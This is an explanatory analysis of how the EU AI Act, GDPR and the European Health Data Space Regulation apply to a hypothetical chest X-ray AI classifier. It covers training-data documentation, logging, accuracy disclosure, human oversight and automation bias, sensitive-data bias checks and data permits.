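The finding on suitability does not show that the templates fail Annex IV, because STANDING Together's recommendations are not a legal test. A template could omit something that matters for health equity and still cover provenance, labelling and cleaning. The finding on use affects a provider more directly, because even a perfect template doesn't help if the dataset's curator never filled it in.

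It is also consistent with what Rostamzadeh and colleagues observed three years earlier, when *Datasheets for Datasets* had 574 citations but only a few of the citing works included a datasheet. The Act's *Recital 89* encourages open-source developers to use "widely adopted documentation practices, such as model cards and data sheets", which is rather optimistic because these practices are not widely adopted in health.

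#### Templates for providers

A provider can also start from a template designed for providers. *TechOps* (2025) offers open-source templates for data, models and applications that are intended to meet the Act's documentation requirements throughout a system's lifecycle. According to the paper, earlier tools either documented particular components or mapped the requirements only at a high level.

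This approach fits Annex IV better in principle, because the technical file concerns a system, not just a dataset. But the claim that the templates fully align with Annex IV comes from their own designers. Using the templates does not give a provider the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would, and they cannot supply facts that the original curator never recorded.

### How the templates match the law

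The table lists typical template questions beside the eight matters in Article 10(2). The questions paraphrase fields that Siddik and Pandit describe and subjects that the Healthsheet interviewees raised. For matters without a separate entry in Annex IV, such as gaps in the data, the second column gives the points where a provider could most naturally discuss them.

| Article 10(2) | Annex IV | Question for the curator | What the provider must add |
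|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Design choices | 2(b) | Why did you create the dataset? | Which diseases its product should mark, and why |
| (b) Collection, origin and original purpose | 2(d) | Where and when did you collect the data, and whom did you leave out? | Why it chose these data, and which of them it used |
| (c) Preparation | 2(d) | Who or what assigned the labels, and under which guidelines? | Its own relabelling, cleaning and merging of sources |
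| (d) Assumptions | 2(b) | How did you define each diagnosis? | Whether that definition fits what the product claims to detect |
| (e) Availability, quantity and suitability | 2(d) and 3 | How many patients are there, and of what age, sex and ethnic origin? | Whether these are enough, and the right patients, for the intended purpose |
| (f) Examination for bias | 2(g) and 3 | Which biases do you think likely? | How the trained system's errors differ between groups |
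| (g) Measures against bias | 2(g) and 5 | What have you done to correct bias? | Whether its measures reduced those differences |
| (h) Gaps and shortcomings | 3 and 5 | What is missing, and why? | Which gaps prevent compliance, and how it will address them |

A good datasheet could answer most of rows (b) and (c), because they concern past events at which the curator was present and the provider usually was not. For row (e), the curator can supply the numbers but can't conclude from them that the data are suitable, because that depends on the product.

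The 4% of public images that come from portable machines amount to 6,000 X-rays, a figure the curator can count once and report to everybody. The small share hardly matters for a classifier meant for outpatients who can walk to a fixed machine. But if the classifier is meant for intensive care, where staff bring the machine to the bed, most of the dataset is the wrong kind of image. Two companies could therefore attach the same accurate datasheet to their files, and only one of them might comply with Article 10.

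Curators can say what they think their data are good for, which is useful, particularly as a warning. If a curator states that nobody checked the labels well enough for clinical use, a notified body will want to know why the provider relied on them anyway. But a curator's intended use is not the provider's intended purpose in the legal sense. A curator who describes a dataset as "suitable for detecting pneumonia in adults" cannot know how much a provider will shrink the images, which hospitals it will sell to or how many missed cases it will consider acceptable.

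Rows (f) and (g) have a similar limit. A classifier trained on equal numbers of men and women may still miss disease more often in one sex, for instance because the signs are harder to see or the labels are worse. The curator can report the dataset's balance, but only a test of the finished system can show the difference in errors.

### Obtaining a datasheet and relying on it

For the hospital archive, the company can settle the matter in the written agreement that Article 25(4) probably requires. The Act does not specify which information the parties must agree on, which Schnurr notes can be an advantage because it leaves room for market practices and solutions that fit the case. The company and the hospital could attach a completed Healthsheet to the contract and agree on a deadline for the hospital to answer further questions. Under *Recital 90*, the European Commission could also recommend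 voluntary model terms for such contracts.

The company has a financial reason to get this agreement in writing. Under the 2026 amendment, "providers and operators" can be fined for breaching their duties under Article 25(4). A hospital that only supplies data does not obviously count as an operator, so the risk seems to fall mainly on the company.

For the public dataset, there may be nobody to ask, so the company has to compare the published documentation with the images and fill the gaps itself, as in the specimen entry. It should do some checking even when the datasheet looks complete, because it would otherwise copy any errors into its own file.

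It should also save a copy of the datasheet for the exact version of the data it used, since the web page may go offline during the ten years that the company must keep the file available. If the curator announces in 2031 that thousands of labels were wrong, the company will need that copy to check whether its classifier learned from them. It must then update the file, even if it finds that the classifier still works.

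## What must be logged, disclosed about accuracy and left to human control?

Under Articles 12 to 15, the provider must design the system to record events as it runs, tell hospitals how accurate it is, and ensure a person can overrule or stop it. The hospital must keep logs, monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it. The law sets no minimum accuracy. In experiments, doctors often follow wrong AI advice, so a hospital cannot rely on human oversight alone.

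### Logging

In the proposal's wording, which the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* reproduces, Article 12 required high-risk systems to record events automatically while operating, in line with "recognised standards or common specifications". The Act dropped the reference to standards. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, the system must be able to log events relevant for:

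- identifying situations in which it may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification;
- helping the provider monitor it after release;
- helping the deployer monitor it in use, which the proposal did not mention.

Neither version lists the events that a chest X-ray system must record, so the company behind the example classifier has to make its own list. Only remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd, has a minimum list, which includes the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result. For each X-ray, the company could sensibly log the time, the software version, the type of X-ray machine, the classifier's score, any error message, and whether the radiologist agreed with the result. Without the radiologist's response, the log would not show whether anyone corrected the classifier. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, offers a non-binding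 guide to logging for use until harmonised standards are ready.

#### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs under their control. This duty falls mainly on the hospital if the example classifier runs on the hospital's own servers, but the company may hold most of the logs if it runs the classifier as an online service. Articles 12 and 19 do not entitle the company to logs that only the hospital controls, so the company should secure access to them in the sales contract.

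The proposal required both parties to keep logs for a period "appropriate" to the system's intended purpose and to other legal obligations. The Act adds a minimum of six months, unless other law, especially privacy law, provides otherwise. The appropriate period is probably longer for the example classifier, which looks for lung disease. If it misses a small tumour in January, doctors may not discover the tumour until the following year, when the hospital could already have deleted the log.

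Under the amended Act (Osborne Clarke's text), a national authority can ask a provider for logs that the provider controls. Deployers have a general duty to cooperate with the authorities.

#### How logs can reveal bias from the training data

Suppose a hospital has logged 10,000 X-rays and compares the classifier's marks with the patients' final diagnoses:

| | Fixed machines | Portable machines |
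|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Marked by the classifier | 1,600 | 800 |
| Correct marks | 800 | 200 |
| False alarms | 800 | 600 |
| False alarms as a share of all X-rays | 10% | 30% |

False alarms are three times as common with portable machines. A higher rate of lung disease among bedridden patients cannot explain this, because it would leave fewer healthy people to wrongly flag as ill. The network may have learned to associate images from portable machines with disease, though tubes or other conditions in these patients could also have caused the errors.

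To find out, the company must connect the logs to its development records. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to Article 12, recommends a unique identifier for each dataset, so that developers can trace a system back to the data used to train it. With the figures in the specimen entry, the company would find that two-thirds of its portable images came from one hospital. It could then retrain the classifier on portable images from elsewhere and see whether the false alarms decreased.

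Missed disease is harder to detect because an unmarked X-ray looks the same in the log whether or not the patient was healthy, so the hospital has to link the log to later diagnoses. To compare ethnic groups, it also needs special-category data, which deployers may now use for this purpose under strict conditions. The Official Journal of the European Union explains that this is allowed because deployers' actions can also cause bias. One condition forbids passing the data to other parties, so the hospital would have to compare the groups itself and send the company only the overall result.

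### Declaring accuracy

Both versions of Article 15 require an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must declare that level and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, the Commission must also encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring performance. This may eventually make products easier to compare.

A single figure can mislead a hospital badly. Suppose the example classifier has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, so it marks 90% of patients with disease and leaves 90% of healthy patients unmarked. The share of marks that are correct also depends on prevalence, which is the share of patients who have the disease:

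correct marks / all marks = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

For 1,000 patients, this gives:

| | 10% prevalence | 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with disease | 100 | 10 |
| Correct marks | 90 | 9 |
| False alarms | 90 | 99 |
| Share of marks that are correct | 50% | 8.3% |
| Share of unmarked patients who are healthy | 98.8% | 99.9% |
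| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |

When the same classifier marks an X-ray, it is right half the time in an emergency department with 10% prevalence, but only about one time in twelve in a screening programme with 1% prevalence. Its accuracy is 90% in both settings. At 1% prevalence, software that never marked an X-ray would be 99% accurate. The classifier would need a specificity of about 99.1% for half of its marks in the screening programme to be correct.

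The company should therefore declare sensitivity and specificity separately and show how often a mark is correct at the prevalence its customers are likely to see. The law does not name these metrics, but the European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions to include, where applicable, information that enables deployers to interpret the output. A radiologist can hardly interpret a mark without knowing whether such marks are usually right.

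#### Performance for particular groups

The proposal required the instructions to state how well the system performs for the people or groups it is meant for. A provider could have argued that one figure for all adult patients was enough. The Act refers more clearly to "specific persons or groups", but requires the information only "when appropriate".

The company could not use that phrase to hide a known weakness, because the instructions must also cover known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy or lead to risks to health, and the phrase does not qualify that duty. If the company's tests show that the example classifier misses more disease in women, it has to tell hospitals. The phrase matters more for groups that the company never tested. Hospitals cannot demand the technical file, so before buying they should ask which groups the company tested and how many patients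 with disease each group contained.

In its comments on the proposal, Italy asked for enough transparency for users to "clearly understand the data management process on which the system is based". The legislators did not adopt this wording.

#### Robustness and cybersecurity

The declared accuracy is of little use if the system fails when conditions change. The proposal required systems to be resilient to errors and faults, and the Act requires them to be "as resilient as possible". As a basic safeguard, the example classifier could reject a side view or a badly exposed image with an error message instead of analysing it.

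Both versions also cover data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the training data, and images altered to make the system fail. The Act adds attacks on pre-trained components. The company in the example built its classifier from a network that someone else had trained on ordinary photographs, so where appropriate, the company needs measures to prevent and detect tampering with that network as well as with its X-rays.

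### What a human overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives five abilities that the overseer must have, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. For a radiologist using the example classifier, they would mean:

- **Understanding and monitoring:** knowing what the classifier can and cannot do, and noticing when it behaves strangely, for instance if it suddenly marks twice as many X-rays as usual.
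- **Awareness of automation bias:** remaining aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.
- **Interpretation:** knowing what a mark or score means and how often it is right.
- **Disregarding the output:** deciding not to use the classifier for a patient, or overriding its result.
- **Stopping the system:** interrupting it with a stop button or similar procedure.

The proposal called for overseers to "fully understand" the system, while the Act calls for them to "properly understand" its relevant capacities and limitations. The Act's wording is more realistic, since nobody can fully explain how a large neural network reaches a particular result. The Act also requires the stop procedure to halt the system "in a safe state". If a radiologist stops the example classifier, the remaining X-rays should carry a notice that it has not analysed them, so that a colleague doesn't mistake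 an unmarked X-ray for a clear one.

The law requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, with some exceptions, so one radiologist can oversee the example classifier.

### How the provider and the hospital share the work

The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The company might add an override button and instruct hospitals to review a sample of unmarked X-rays every month. The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the hospital's own duties. Together, the two sets of duties look like this:

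| Subject | The company, as provider | The hospital, as deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Writes them, including accuracy, limits and oversight measures | Takes measures to ensure that staff follow them |
| Input data | Specifies suitable X-rays, when appropriate | Ensures that the X-rays it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative |
| Logs | Builds the logging function, explains it where relevant, and keeps the logs it controls | Keeps the logs it controls |
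| Oversight | Designs the system so that people can oversee it | Assigns people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| Risks | Investigates, informs the authorities and corrects, disables or recalls a system that breaks the rules | Monitors the system, suspends it if it may present a risk, and informs the company and the authorities |

The proposal required less of hospitals than the Act does. It did not require them to assign competent overseers, and it left them to organise their own resources for the oversight measures the provider indicated. A hospital that suspected a risk had to tell the provider or distributor, and under the Act it must also tell the market surveillance authority.

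The Act also added "sufficiently representative" to the rule on input data. This requirement is awkward for a hospital because the hospital cannot choose which patients fall ill. In practice, it should compare its patients with those the company designed the system for. For example, it should not run children's X-rays through a classifier meant for adults.

The 2026 amendment relaxed a separate duty on staff knowledge of AI. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge, but now they only have to take measures to support its development. The radiologists who oversee the example classifier must still have the necessary competence and training, because Article 26 requires this separately.

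A hospital must inform patients if it uses an Annex III system, such as emergency triage software, to make or assist decisions about them. This rule does not cover the example classifier if it is high-risk only as a medical device. Employers must also inform workers who will be subject to a high-risk system. If the logs record how quickly each radiologist reads X-rays, the hospital would be wise to treat its radiologists as subject to the system.

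### What happens when the AI is wrong

Researchers can measure automation bias by giving clinicians wrong AI advice on cases with a known answer. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) compared how accurately participants interpreted X-rays before and after AI feedback, given as a yes-or-no decision and a heatmap highlighting parts of the image. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, with a larger fall of 9.6 points among students.

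These figures suggest that good advice helps on balance. If the effects stayed the same, an AI system that was right nine times in ten would raise participants' accuracy by 0.9 × 13.4 − 0.1 × 4.8, or about 11.6 points. But an average can hide a serious problem, as it did for the students, whose accuracy rose 4.4 points across all examinations but fell 3.4 points on those that showed disease.

An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Radiologists had to choose a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting mammograms:

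| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with correct advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The table compares wrong advice with correct advice, so the correct suggestions may account for some of the gap. The X-ray study compared participants with their own earlier answers, which is a fairer measure of harm. A wrong BI-RADS category does not always mean a missed cancer. Advice that is wrong in 12 of 40 cases would also be poor for a product on sale. The experiment shows that even experts are susceptible, but it can't be used to estimate how many diagnoses a hospital would get wrong.

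*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals with a similar pattern. Correct AI advice made accurate decisions much more likely, while wrong advice made participants less accurate than they were without AI. The review also reports that people defer more when an output is hard to check, and that explanations do not reliably help and sometimes increase trust in a wrong answer. This is a problem for the example classifier if its main oversight tool is a heatmap.

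*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) reports the finding closest to the example classifier. Clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect AI advice on chest X-rays even after researchers had told them that the system was unreliable. This is hard to reconcile with a legal duty that relies on awareness.

*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026) also found a large benefit: AI assistance improved emergency specialists' results by 42.6 percentage points in subtle cases of pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The study suggests that AI alerts affect junior doctors most, whether the alerts are correct or incorrect. Keeping AI away from junior doctors would therefore also deprive them of the benefit of correct alerts.

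### Can the oversight duty work as written?

The chest X-ray evidence suggests that warning radiologists in the instructions not to trust the classifier too much would achieve little. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, expect some providers to treat the automation-bias requirement as a mere notification requirement. They argue against that reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so measures should make automation bias less likely.

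Their reading is persuasive, and the company has better options than a warning, for example hiding the classifier's result until the radiologist has recorded a first opinion. Participants in the X-ray study also answered before seeing the AI's answer, which may be one reason wrong advice did less damage there than in the mammogram experiment. But the two studies differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove this, and a separate first reading takes time that hospitals may have bought the classifier to save.

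Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias also depends on workload, tiredness and the working environment, which the hospital controls, not the company. Yet the Act mentions automation bias only in the article on providers. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest reading the hospital's duty to assign trained and supported overseers as covering automation bias too. On that reading, a hospital that gave one radiologist twice the usual number of X-rays because an AI also checks them could be in breach, even if the company had designed the system well.

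Enforcement would be difficult, because a single missed tumour does not show that the radiologist relied on the classifier. The radiologist might have missed it anyway. Laux and Ruschemeier think that expert review is the most practical form of proof, and that experts could look for signs of inattention in the time stamps of decisions. For instance, a log might show that a radiologist accepted 200 results in a row after two seconds each. Later scans and tissue samples often show whether a patient had the disease, which gives medicine an advantage over fields such as hiring, where people may disagree about what a fair decision would have been.

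Overseers can also trust a system too little. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may design their systems to encourage overcorrection, because Article 14 mentions only the risk of too much trust. A radiologist who had learned to dismiss the classifier's marks could miss disease that it had found.

A reasonable defence of Article 14 is that human oversight is only one safeguard among several, aimed particularly at risks that persist despite the other requirements. Article 9 also requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control those that remain, and to provide information and, where appropriate, training. If the company knows that the example classifier misses disease in women, it cannot leave radiologists to catch errors that better training data would fix.

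This defence works only if the safeguards do not fail together. Suppose the classifier misses 10% of disease and a radiologist working alone misses 20%. If the radiologist accepts every correct mark and reads the unmarked X-rays as carefully as before, together they miss 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. If the radiologist instead overlooks 80% of the disease left unmarked because they trust the classifier, together they miss 0.1 × 0.8, or 8%. That is still much better than the radiologist alone, but four times what the company would expect if it assumed the two worked independently. If gaps in the training data concentrate the classifier's misses in one group of patients, most of the extra missed disease will be in that group.

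The company can measure this before launch by testing radiologists and the classifier together, including cases the classifier gets wrong. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a randomised simulation of this kind, designed to study both diagnostic benefit and overreliance. Article 14 does not expressly require such a trial, but if the company's risk assessment depends on radiologists catching the classifier's mistakes, its notified body would have good reason to ask for evidence that they do.

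## What do privacy law and the European Health Data Space require of those who hold the data?

EU privacy law restricts much of the information a provider needs to check a medical AI system for ethnic or disability bias. The AI Act contains an exception for such checks, and since July 2026 more organisations can use it. The European Health Data Space Regulation places duties directly on hospitals and other data holders. From 26 March 2029, they must describe their datasets for a public catalogue and, on request, supply data to a public body. That body lets permit holders use the data in a secure environment for purposes including training AI. Some datasets will also carry a quality label, but this will not show that an AI system complies with Article 10.

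### Why a bias check needs restricted data

To check whether the example classifier misses more disease in one ethnic group than in another, the company has to know each patient's ethnic origin. In the specimen entry for its technical file, ethnic origin is known for none of the 85,000 patients. The company could therefore report excellent average sensitivity without noticing that sensitivity was much lower for a minority.

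The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes this information hard to obtain. Its Article 9 prohibits processing special-category data unless an exception applies. The notes to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* list the categories, which include ethnic origin, health data, genetic data, religious beliefs and sexual orientation. Information about a disability is usually health data. Sex and age are not on the list, but X-rays and diagnoses are health data, so even using them to compare men and women needs an exception under Article 9.

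Disability matters for this classifier because a severely curved spine changes how the lungs look on an X-ray, and patients who cannot stand may have their X-rays taken lying down. The network may have been trained on few such images. The hospital's records may show which patients have these disabilities, but if the company received only the images, it can't check the classifier's results for those patients.

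*Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) discusses this clash between non-discrimination law and data protection law, both of which protect patients here. A register of patients' ethnic origin can be misused, but a company that never looks at ethnic origin may not discover which patients its product harms.

The company could ask patients for explicit consent, which is one of the GDPR's exceptions. This might work for a new test set of a few hundred people. It would be much harder for an archive going back to 2018, and the patients who agree may differ from those who refuse.

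IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR* warns that organisations could abuse such an exception, and that developing non-discriminatory AI may be impossible even with data on ethnicity. The company might learn that its classifier performs worse for one group and still not know how to fix it.

### From Article 10(5) to Article 4a

Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR allows EU law to permit the use of special-category data for reasons of substantial public interest. The Commission relied on this in Article 10(5) of its 2021 AI Act proposal, which let providers of high-risk AI systems process such data where strictly necessary to monitor, detect and correct bias. The proposal required appropriate safeguards, including limits on re-use and measures such as pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.

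The Act turned the safeguards into six conditions, and Recital 70 expressly treats bias correction as a matter of substantial public interest. The 2026 amendment moved the permission to a new Article 4a but, according to the Official Journal of the European Union, kept the same limitations, conditions and safeguards. The EU's two privacy bodies, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, issued a joint opinion on the amendment on 20 January 2026, before its adoption.

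Article 4a is in a chapter that already applies, so the company has been able to use the permission since 27 July 2026, before its duties under Article 10 begin.

Article 4a allows two groups to process special-category data "exceptionally":

- Providers of high-risk AI systems may do so to the extent strictly necessary for the bias detection and correction that Article 10 requires.
- Deployers of high-risk AI systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, may do so to the extent strictly necessary to detect and correct biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 4a does not oblige them to look for bias.

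Both groups must follow the GDPR and meet all six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective for the purpose.
- The organisation technically limits re-use of the data and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
- It strictly controls and documents access, so that only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data.
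- It does not pass the data to other parties or let them have access.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its GDPR records explain why it strictly needed these data and why other data would not have achieved the purpose.

Under the first condition, the company would have to consider synthetic X-rays, but these would probably be a poor test, because software trained on few real images from a minority cannot reliably show how disease looks in that group. Country of birth might substitute for ethnic origin, but if the company uses it to infer ethnic origin, it may be processing special-category data anyway.

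Read literally, the ban on access by other parties would stop even a notified body from repeating the bias check on the same records. A more practical reading would allow access that the law requires, but Article 4a does not contain that exception.

The deletion rule causes trouble if the company retrains its classifier every year. Each new version could have a new bias, and the company may have already deleted the data it needs to detect it. The company could argue that it has not "corrected" the bias until it stops changing the system, but that would let it keep the data for years, which is hard to reconcile with a permission for exceptional use.

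Article 4a also does not require a hospital that only supplies an archive to record patients' ethnic origin, and the hospital still needs another GDPR exception before it can share that information. Article 4a's permission does not cover ordinary training either, so the company needs a separate legal basis for training its network to recognise disease from patients' X-rays. The European Health Data Space partly provides that basis.

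### What data holders must do

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025) creates a common system for "secondary use" of health data, meaning use for purposes other than those they were collected for. Its preamble gives a broad description of data holders that includes hospitals and other care providers, organisations that carry out health research, and developers of healthcare products or services. The company behind the example classifier may therefore be a data holder itself. Individual researchers and microenterprises are exempt unless a member state decides otherwise.

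Each member state must designate at least one health data access body, a public body that decides who may use the data. Under Article 60, a data holder must:

- give this body a description of its dataset, and check at least once a year that the description is accurate and up to date;
- hand over data covered by a permit within three months of the body's request, or up to six in justified cases;
- supply enough documentation for the body to verify any quality label on the dataset.

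These duties apply whether or not anyone builds an AI system, unlike the data duties in the AI Act. A hospital that breaches them risks a fine of up to €10 million or, if it is an undertaking, 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state may decide whether its public bodies can be fined.

The rules take effect in stages:

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2027 | The Regulation in general. By this date, member states must name their access bodies, and the Commission must specify the catalogue descriptions, the label and the secure environments for using data |
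| 26 March 2029 | Most rules on secondary use, including for data from electronic health records |
| 26 March 2031 | The duty to share genetic data, clinical trial data, research cohorts and data on social or environmental influences on health |
| 26 March 2035 | The rules under which non-EU countries can join the cross-border system |

The preamble lists radiology images among the usual contents of health records, so the 2029 date should apply to a hospital's X-rays. That date falls almost eight months after the AI Act's duties begin for medical devices. A company that plans to launch in August 2028 will have to get its data and documentation in other ways. The system is also unlikely to help with the example classifier's public images, because they come from a hospital outside the EU.

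### From catalogue entry to trained classifier

The company obtained its first archive under a written agreement, and the Regulation does not prohibit such agreements. Suppose that in April 2029 the company wants to retrain the classifier on portable X-ray images from a second hospital, because two-thirds of the portable images it already has came from the first.

The company would start with the public catalogue, which describes each dataset's source, scope, main characteristics and nature, and the conditions for access. An EU catalogue will connect the national ones. The company can find portable X-rays this way only if the hospital has given enough detail.

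#### The application

The company then applies to the health data access body for a permit. Article 53 allows only certain purposes, including scientific research that ensures high levels of quality and safety in healthcare or medical devices. Such research includes "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms" and, according to the preamble, can be privately funded. Article 54 prohibits uses such as advertising and setting insurance premiums, so the company could not use the permit to build a tool that prices health insurance.

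"Research" has a wider meaning here than in the AI Act's exemption for systems that serve only scientific research. Training a commercial classifier can qualify for a permit as research, but the finished product will still have to meet Articles 9 to 15.

In its application, the company must explain the intended use and expected benefit, describe the data and list the people who will have access. If it requests pseudonymised data, it must also justify why anonymised data would not be enough. It needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR, which would probably be its legitimate interests. The European Health Data Space Regulation is designed to provide the additional safeguards that Article 9 of the GDPR requires for health data. Member states may no longer require patients' consent for this kind of use, although they can add stricter safeguards for some data, such as genetic data.

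If the hospital's records include ethnic origin, the company may also want to use them for a bias check. It is unclear whether the permit would be enough or whether the conditions of Article 4a would also apply, so the company should plan to meet both.

#### The wait

The access body normally has three months to decide on a complete application, the hospital then has three months to deliver the data, and the body has another two months to make the data available. A complete application submitted at the start of April 2029 could lead to usable images in December, eight months later. If the body extends its own deadline and the hospital's by three months each, the wait grows to 14 months. The body can also set a longer period for the last step.

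Fees must be in proportion to the cost of making the data available, and can include compensation for the hospital's work in compiling and preparing the images. Under this system the hospital can recover its costs but cannot charge as much as buyers are willing to pay.

#### Patients who opt out

Patients can refuse secondary use at any time without giving a reason. A refusal does not affect permits that the access body has already issued. Member states can create exceptions for certain public purposes, but only public bodies and entities that carry out public tasks can use them, not ordinary companies.

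Opt-outs protect patients' choice, but they can make an archive less representative. Suppose a minority makes up 2% of a hospital's patients, and 30% of the minority opt out, compared with 5% of everyone else. The minority's share of the remaining records is then:

(0.02 × 0.70) / (0.02 × 0.70 + 0.98 × 0.95) ≈ 0.015, or 1.5%

The minority has lost about a quarter of its share, and the company might not notice, because its data include only the patients who remain. The company should ask the access body how many patients opted out and whether the rate differed between groups.

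#### Training without taking the images away

The company must use the X-rays in a secure processing environment, a protected computer system that only the people named in the permit may enter. It cannot copy them to its own computers. The access body must keep logs of their access for at least a year. To train on old and new images together, the company would have to bring its own 190,000 images into the environment and describe them in its application.

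Users may download only non-personal data, and Article 73 of the Regulation does not mention trained models, so it is unclear whether the company may take the trained network out. A network stores learned weights, not copies of X-rays, but some networks memorise parts of their training data. Before training, the company should agree with the access body on how to test for this. Taking out a network that contains personal data could lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

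The same restrictions complicate the AI Act assessment, because users may not show the data to anyone the permit doesn't cover. If the company expects its notified body to inspect the images, it should ask for the permit to include the assessors.

#### What the company owes afterwards

The company must publish its results, which may contain only anonymous data, within 18 months of finishing its work in the environment. If one of its radiologists notices a tumour that nobody had reported, the company must tell the access body, which informs the hospital. National law determines how the hospital informs the patient, who can ask not to be told.

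Correcting the labels could also benefit others. Member states may make rules on improved datasets. Under the approach envisaged in the preamble, users would return these datasets to the original data holder free of charge, and the holder should then make them available. The next user would then not need to check the same labels, but the company would have paid for work that may help a competitor.

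A permit can last up to ten years and can be extended once, by up to ten more. The access body must delete the data from the environment within six months of the permit's expiry, but the company can ask it to store the formula used to create the dataset. This would be wise, because an authority may question the classifier years later. A dataset recreated under a new permit might still differ from the original, since it would exclude patients who had opted out in the meantime.

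### Would a quality label show compliance with Article 10?

A data quality and utility label describes a dataset's quality and possible uses. The hospital applies it to its own data. Labels are voluntary, except for datasets collected and processed with EU or national public funding. Read literally, this exception could include the ordinary archive of a state-funded hospital. But the preamble discusses public funding for collecting data for research or statistics, so the legislators may have meant only such projects.

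CORDIS's *Quality, Utility and Maturity Measured* describes QUANTUM, a project that is developing the label. Article 78 sets out six elements, which overlap with Article 10 of the AI Act but leave the company with work of its own:

| Element of the label | What it could tell the company about an X-ray archive | What the company must still do under Article 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Data documentation | Source, format and meaning of each field | Justify its own design choices and assumptions |
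| Technical quality | Completeness, accuracy, consistency and duplicates | Judge whether the remaining errors matter for its product |
| Quality management | How mature the hospital's reviews, audits and bias examination are | Examine the data for harmful biases and correct them |
| Coverage | The period and population, and how representative any sample is | Compare these patients with those its product is for |
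| Access and provision | How quickly the hospital adds and supplies data | Nothing specific |
| Modifications | Whether the hospital merged or linked datasets | Check the effects of combining the archive with its other data |

The overlap is deliberate. When the Commission specifies the label, it must take into account Article 10 and any harmonised standards that support it. The preamble adds Annex IV, which lists the contents of the technical file. If this works, a provider could copy the label's figures on completeness or coverage into its file without converting them from a different system.

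The label still cannot establish compliance, because a dataset that meets none of the quality requirements receives the lowest class and remains available. The access body assesses a label only if it has reason to believe the label is inaccurate. Neither law gives a labelled dataset the presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised standard.

Even an accurate label, like a datasheet, describes the dataset but not whether it suits a particular product. An archive in the highest class could still be wrong for the example classifier. Another could suit it well but have a lower class because the hospital is slow to supply its data.

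Each document therefore has its own role:

| Document | Law it serves | Who prepares it | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue description | European Health Data Space | The hospital supplies it and the access body publishes it | Anyone looking for data |
| Quality and utility label | European Health Data Space | The hospital | Users of the data and the access body |
| Data permit | European Health Data Space | The access body | The company |
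| Processing records, with the reasons for using sensitive data | GDPR and Article 4a of the AI Act | The company | Privacy authorities |
| Technical file | AI Act and device law | The company | The notified body and national authorities |
| Datasheet from the hospital | None requires it, but the company can use it in the technical file | The hospital | The company |

The catalogue description comes closest to the data section of the technical file. It covers a dataset's source, scope and main characteristics, and Annex IV requires nearly the same information about training data. But Annex IV also covers labelling and cleaning, which are not on the Regulation's list for the catalogue. The Commission has until 26 March 2027 to set the minimum elements of a description. If the Commission included the labelling method, each hospital could describe it once instead of separately for each company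 that wants to use its data.

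## How far do existing healthcare datasets and products meet these requirements?

Many public medical image datasets lack information that a provider needs for its technical file, such as the patients' age and sex or the source of the labels. Some also have labels or patient groups that would make them unsuitable for some products. The technical files for AI products already on the EU market are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the data are good enough. Studies of these products mostly measure what manufacturers have chosen to publish.

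The duties do not apply yet, so no shortfall breaches them today. Whether it would do so later depends on what is missing. For a company selling a chest X-ray product, the differences look like this:

- **Unsuitable data:** the test set contains so few women with lung disease that the company cannot tell whether its product misses more disease in women. This could breach Article 10.
- **Undocumented data:** the images may include plenty of women, but nobody recorded the patients' sex. The company cannot describe its data properly in the technical file or show that they are representative, however good the images are.
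- **Unpublished documentation:** the company recorded all this in its technical file but not on its website. This breaches neither Article 10 nor Article 11, because neither requires publication.

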